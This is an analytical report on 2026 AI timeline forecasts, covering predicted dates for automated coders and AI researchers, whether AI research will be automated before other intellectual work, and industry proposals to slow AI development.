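The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizon to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. But nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or how much faster horizons will grow as they get longer. According to METR, changing the parameter that controls this growth can move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative model with 8 parameters instead of 33, partly to avoid such sensitivity.

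In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one, which they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of around May 2028.

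All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But they all estimated when AI would automate coding, so their agreement is no evidence about when it will automate bookkeeping. The revenue method may also become less reliable as AI companies sell more office tools, because those sales can grow without progress toward an Automated Coder.

The forecasts changed sharply after METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of such a large effect so soon at less than 4%. They now used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all of AI R&D, would arrive.

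| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in AI ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

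Most of these dates fall in 2027, a big change from August, when Halstead gave only a 60% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030.

The group's other forecast, a 35% to 65% chance of all-round AI before 2028, depends heavily on why coding is ahead. If other fields lag mainly because companies have neglected them, a company with a million automated researchers could assign some to law and accounting, and those fields would soon catch up. If the main problem is a lack of data and quick ways to check results, the researchers would still need private records from hospitals and offices, and might have to wait months to learn whether a decision was good. If the remaining work is intrinsically harder, they would need to make larger advances before AI could do it.

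The AI Futures Project model leaves much of this out. Its August version implicitly assumed that data would improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thought that modelling data separately would probably make its forecast dates a bit later, at least where companies cannot rely fully on artificial data.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a stronger version of this objection. METR studied how far AI has automated AI research, so its report contains no evidence that an automated researcher would soon master other work. People who expect slow progress often predict that a lack of data from other fields will be the bottleneck, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely.

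Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even the evidence about AI research comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate of the acceleration also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. By one model, doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast. That is about a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so it would leave most of the acceleration unexplained.

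Tadepalli's other evidence is an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the comparison leaves out part of what AI contributes. If Tadepalli is right, automated research will arrive later, though it could still come before most other jobs are automated.

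### Steady for AI researchers, abrupt for everyone else

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka predicts that AI will take over AI research fairly steadily and other intellectual work more suddenly. Companies use each improvement to their own research as soon as they can, while possible improvements in other fields go unused for perhaps a year or two until companies turn to them.

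If other fields lag more because they lack data and quick checks than because companies have neglected them, automation should spread gradually. Companies would move first into work with good records and quick checks, such as parts of accounting, and take much longer to reach management. They would find few easy gains, because each field would need its own data.

In the invented example of coding and bookkeeping, shifting effort to bookkeeping would cause an abrupt change only if each unit of effort had a large effect. Suppose coding reaches its threshold after two years and the company then moves all its effort, 1.2 units a year, to bookkeeping. If each unit adds 1 to bookkeeping ability, yearly growth in that ability jumps from 1.2 to 2.2, and bookkeeping reaches its threshold 1.2 years after the move. If poor data cuts the effect of each unit to 0.2, yearly growth rises only from 1.04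 to 1.24, and bookkeeping reaches its threshold 2.4 years after the move.

A company would also have many jobs to automate. If it divided the 1.2 units of effort equally among 20 of them, each would get 0.06, less than the 0.2 that bookkeeping received before. Many jobs would change abruptly at once only if automated researchers increased the total effort enormously.

So far in 2026, automation seems to be spreading gradually across different kinds of work. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work, and AI companies bought simulated offices to train their models, before anyone had fully automated AI research. This is consistent with Paleka's argument, which makes an exception for work that earns money.

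Time horizons are roughly 37 to 60 times longer for coding than for computer use. If both double every 3.6 to 4.3 months, computer use is about 19 to 25 months behind. That is close to Paleka's "year or two", but a steady delay fits gradual progress just as well. Office workers might still find the change sudden, because an agent that often fails can be almost useless to them until it becomes reliable.

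A better test will come if companies automate AI research. Paleka's view would gain support if AI then improved sharply within months at many unrelated jobs, including ones with few public records. If it improved quickly only where companies had already collected good data, the gradual view would be more plausible.

### Whether the order is a choice

If AI learned coding first because companies targeted it, they could change the order by targeting other skills. A company could buy fewer coding tasks and more simulations of office work, or a government could pay nurses and accountants to create scored training tasks. AI would then learn those skills sooner, but this spending would delay the automation of AI research only if it took staff or computing power away from that effort.

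Transfer between skills makes the order harder to control. Suppose the company in the invented example had put all 1.2 units into bookkeeping from the start, and each unit had also added 0.5 to coding ability. Bookkeeping would have reached its threshold after 2.3 years and coding after 3.75. This would have reversed the order but delayed coding by less than two years. General progress and transfer still improve a skill considerably when a company stops aiming at it.

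A company that changed its priorities alone would also lose money and fall behind its rivals in research. Programmers were still the heaviest spenders on AI in 2026, and a rival that kept training coding agents could sell them and use them in its own research. A government could reduce the financial loss by paying for other kinds of training, but to keep the company from falling behind, it would need to bind several companies to the same change, probably in several countries.

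Companies could more easily change which research skills they train. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes that companies train AI to do research with people rather than replace them. Weston and Foerster, who worked at Meta, argue that AI got better at coding because companies put so much effort into it, and that similar effort would make it better at working with researchers. Companies would build benchmarks and training data for each stage of joint research, from choosing a problem to analysing errors.

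Before running any experiments, an AI trained to collaborate with researchers might ask them what result would change their minds. Weston and Foerster expect joint research to produce major new methods sooner than fully autonomous research would, and to give people more chances to guide it. They offer no experiment to support the prediction about speed. Training an AI to collaborate would also take a lot of human time, because a person may have to work with it for hours before anyone can score the result.

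Their proposal would change the order within AI research but still put AI research ahead of most other work. They hope to extend joint research to other subjects later, and expect it eventually to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. Companies might adopt the proposal just to work faster. Paleka recommends combining people and AI for that reason, because their strengths differ and together they can get from an idea to a result sooner.

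### Proposals to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, provided that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) considered such an agreement unlikely because the companies were racing each other and several were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for its own share sale a week earlier.

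In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks if companies used the time for alignment research. Most of his plan required cooperation between companies and governments, including authoritarian ones (Choe, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with his assessment, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman also said that OpenAI would wait until 2027 to sell shares while it focused on safety.

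A general pause would delay the automation of both AI research and office work, so it would not necessarily change which came first. But if companies could still adapt existing models to other jobs during the pause, automation of those jobs might catch up. A limit on using AI to build better AI would change the order more directly, though companies would have to distinguish that use from ordinary programming.

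Anthropic's main reason for continuing is that stopping alone would achieve little. In February it dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors continued, according to Nolan. Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September, described colleagues who felt their companies were "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". They feared taking part in enormous harm, but also feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.
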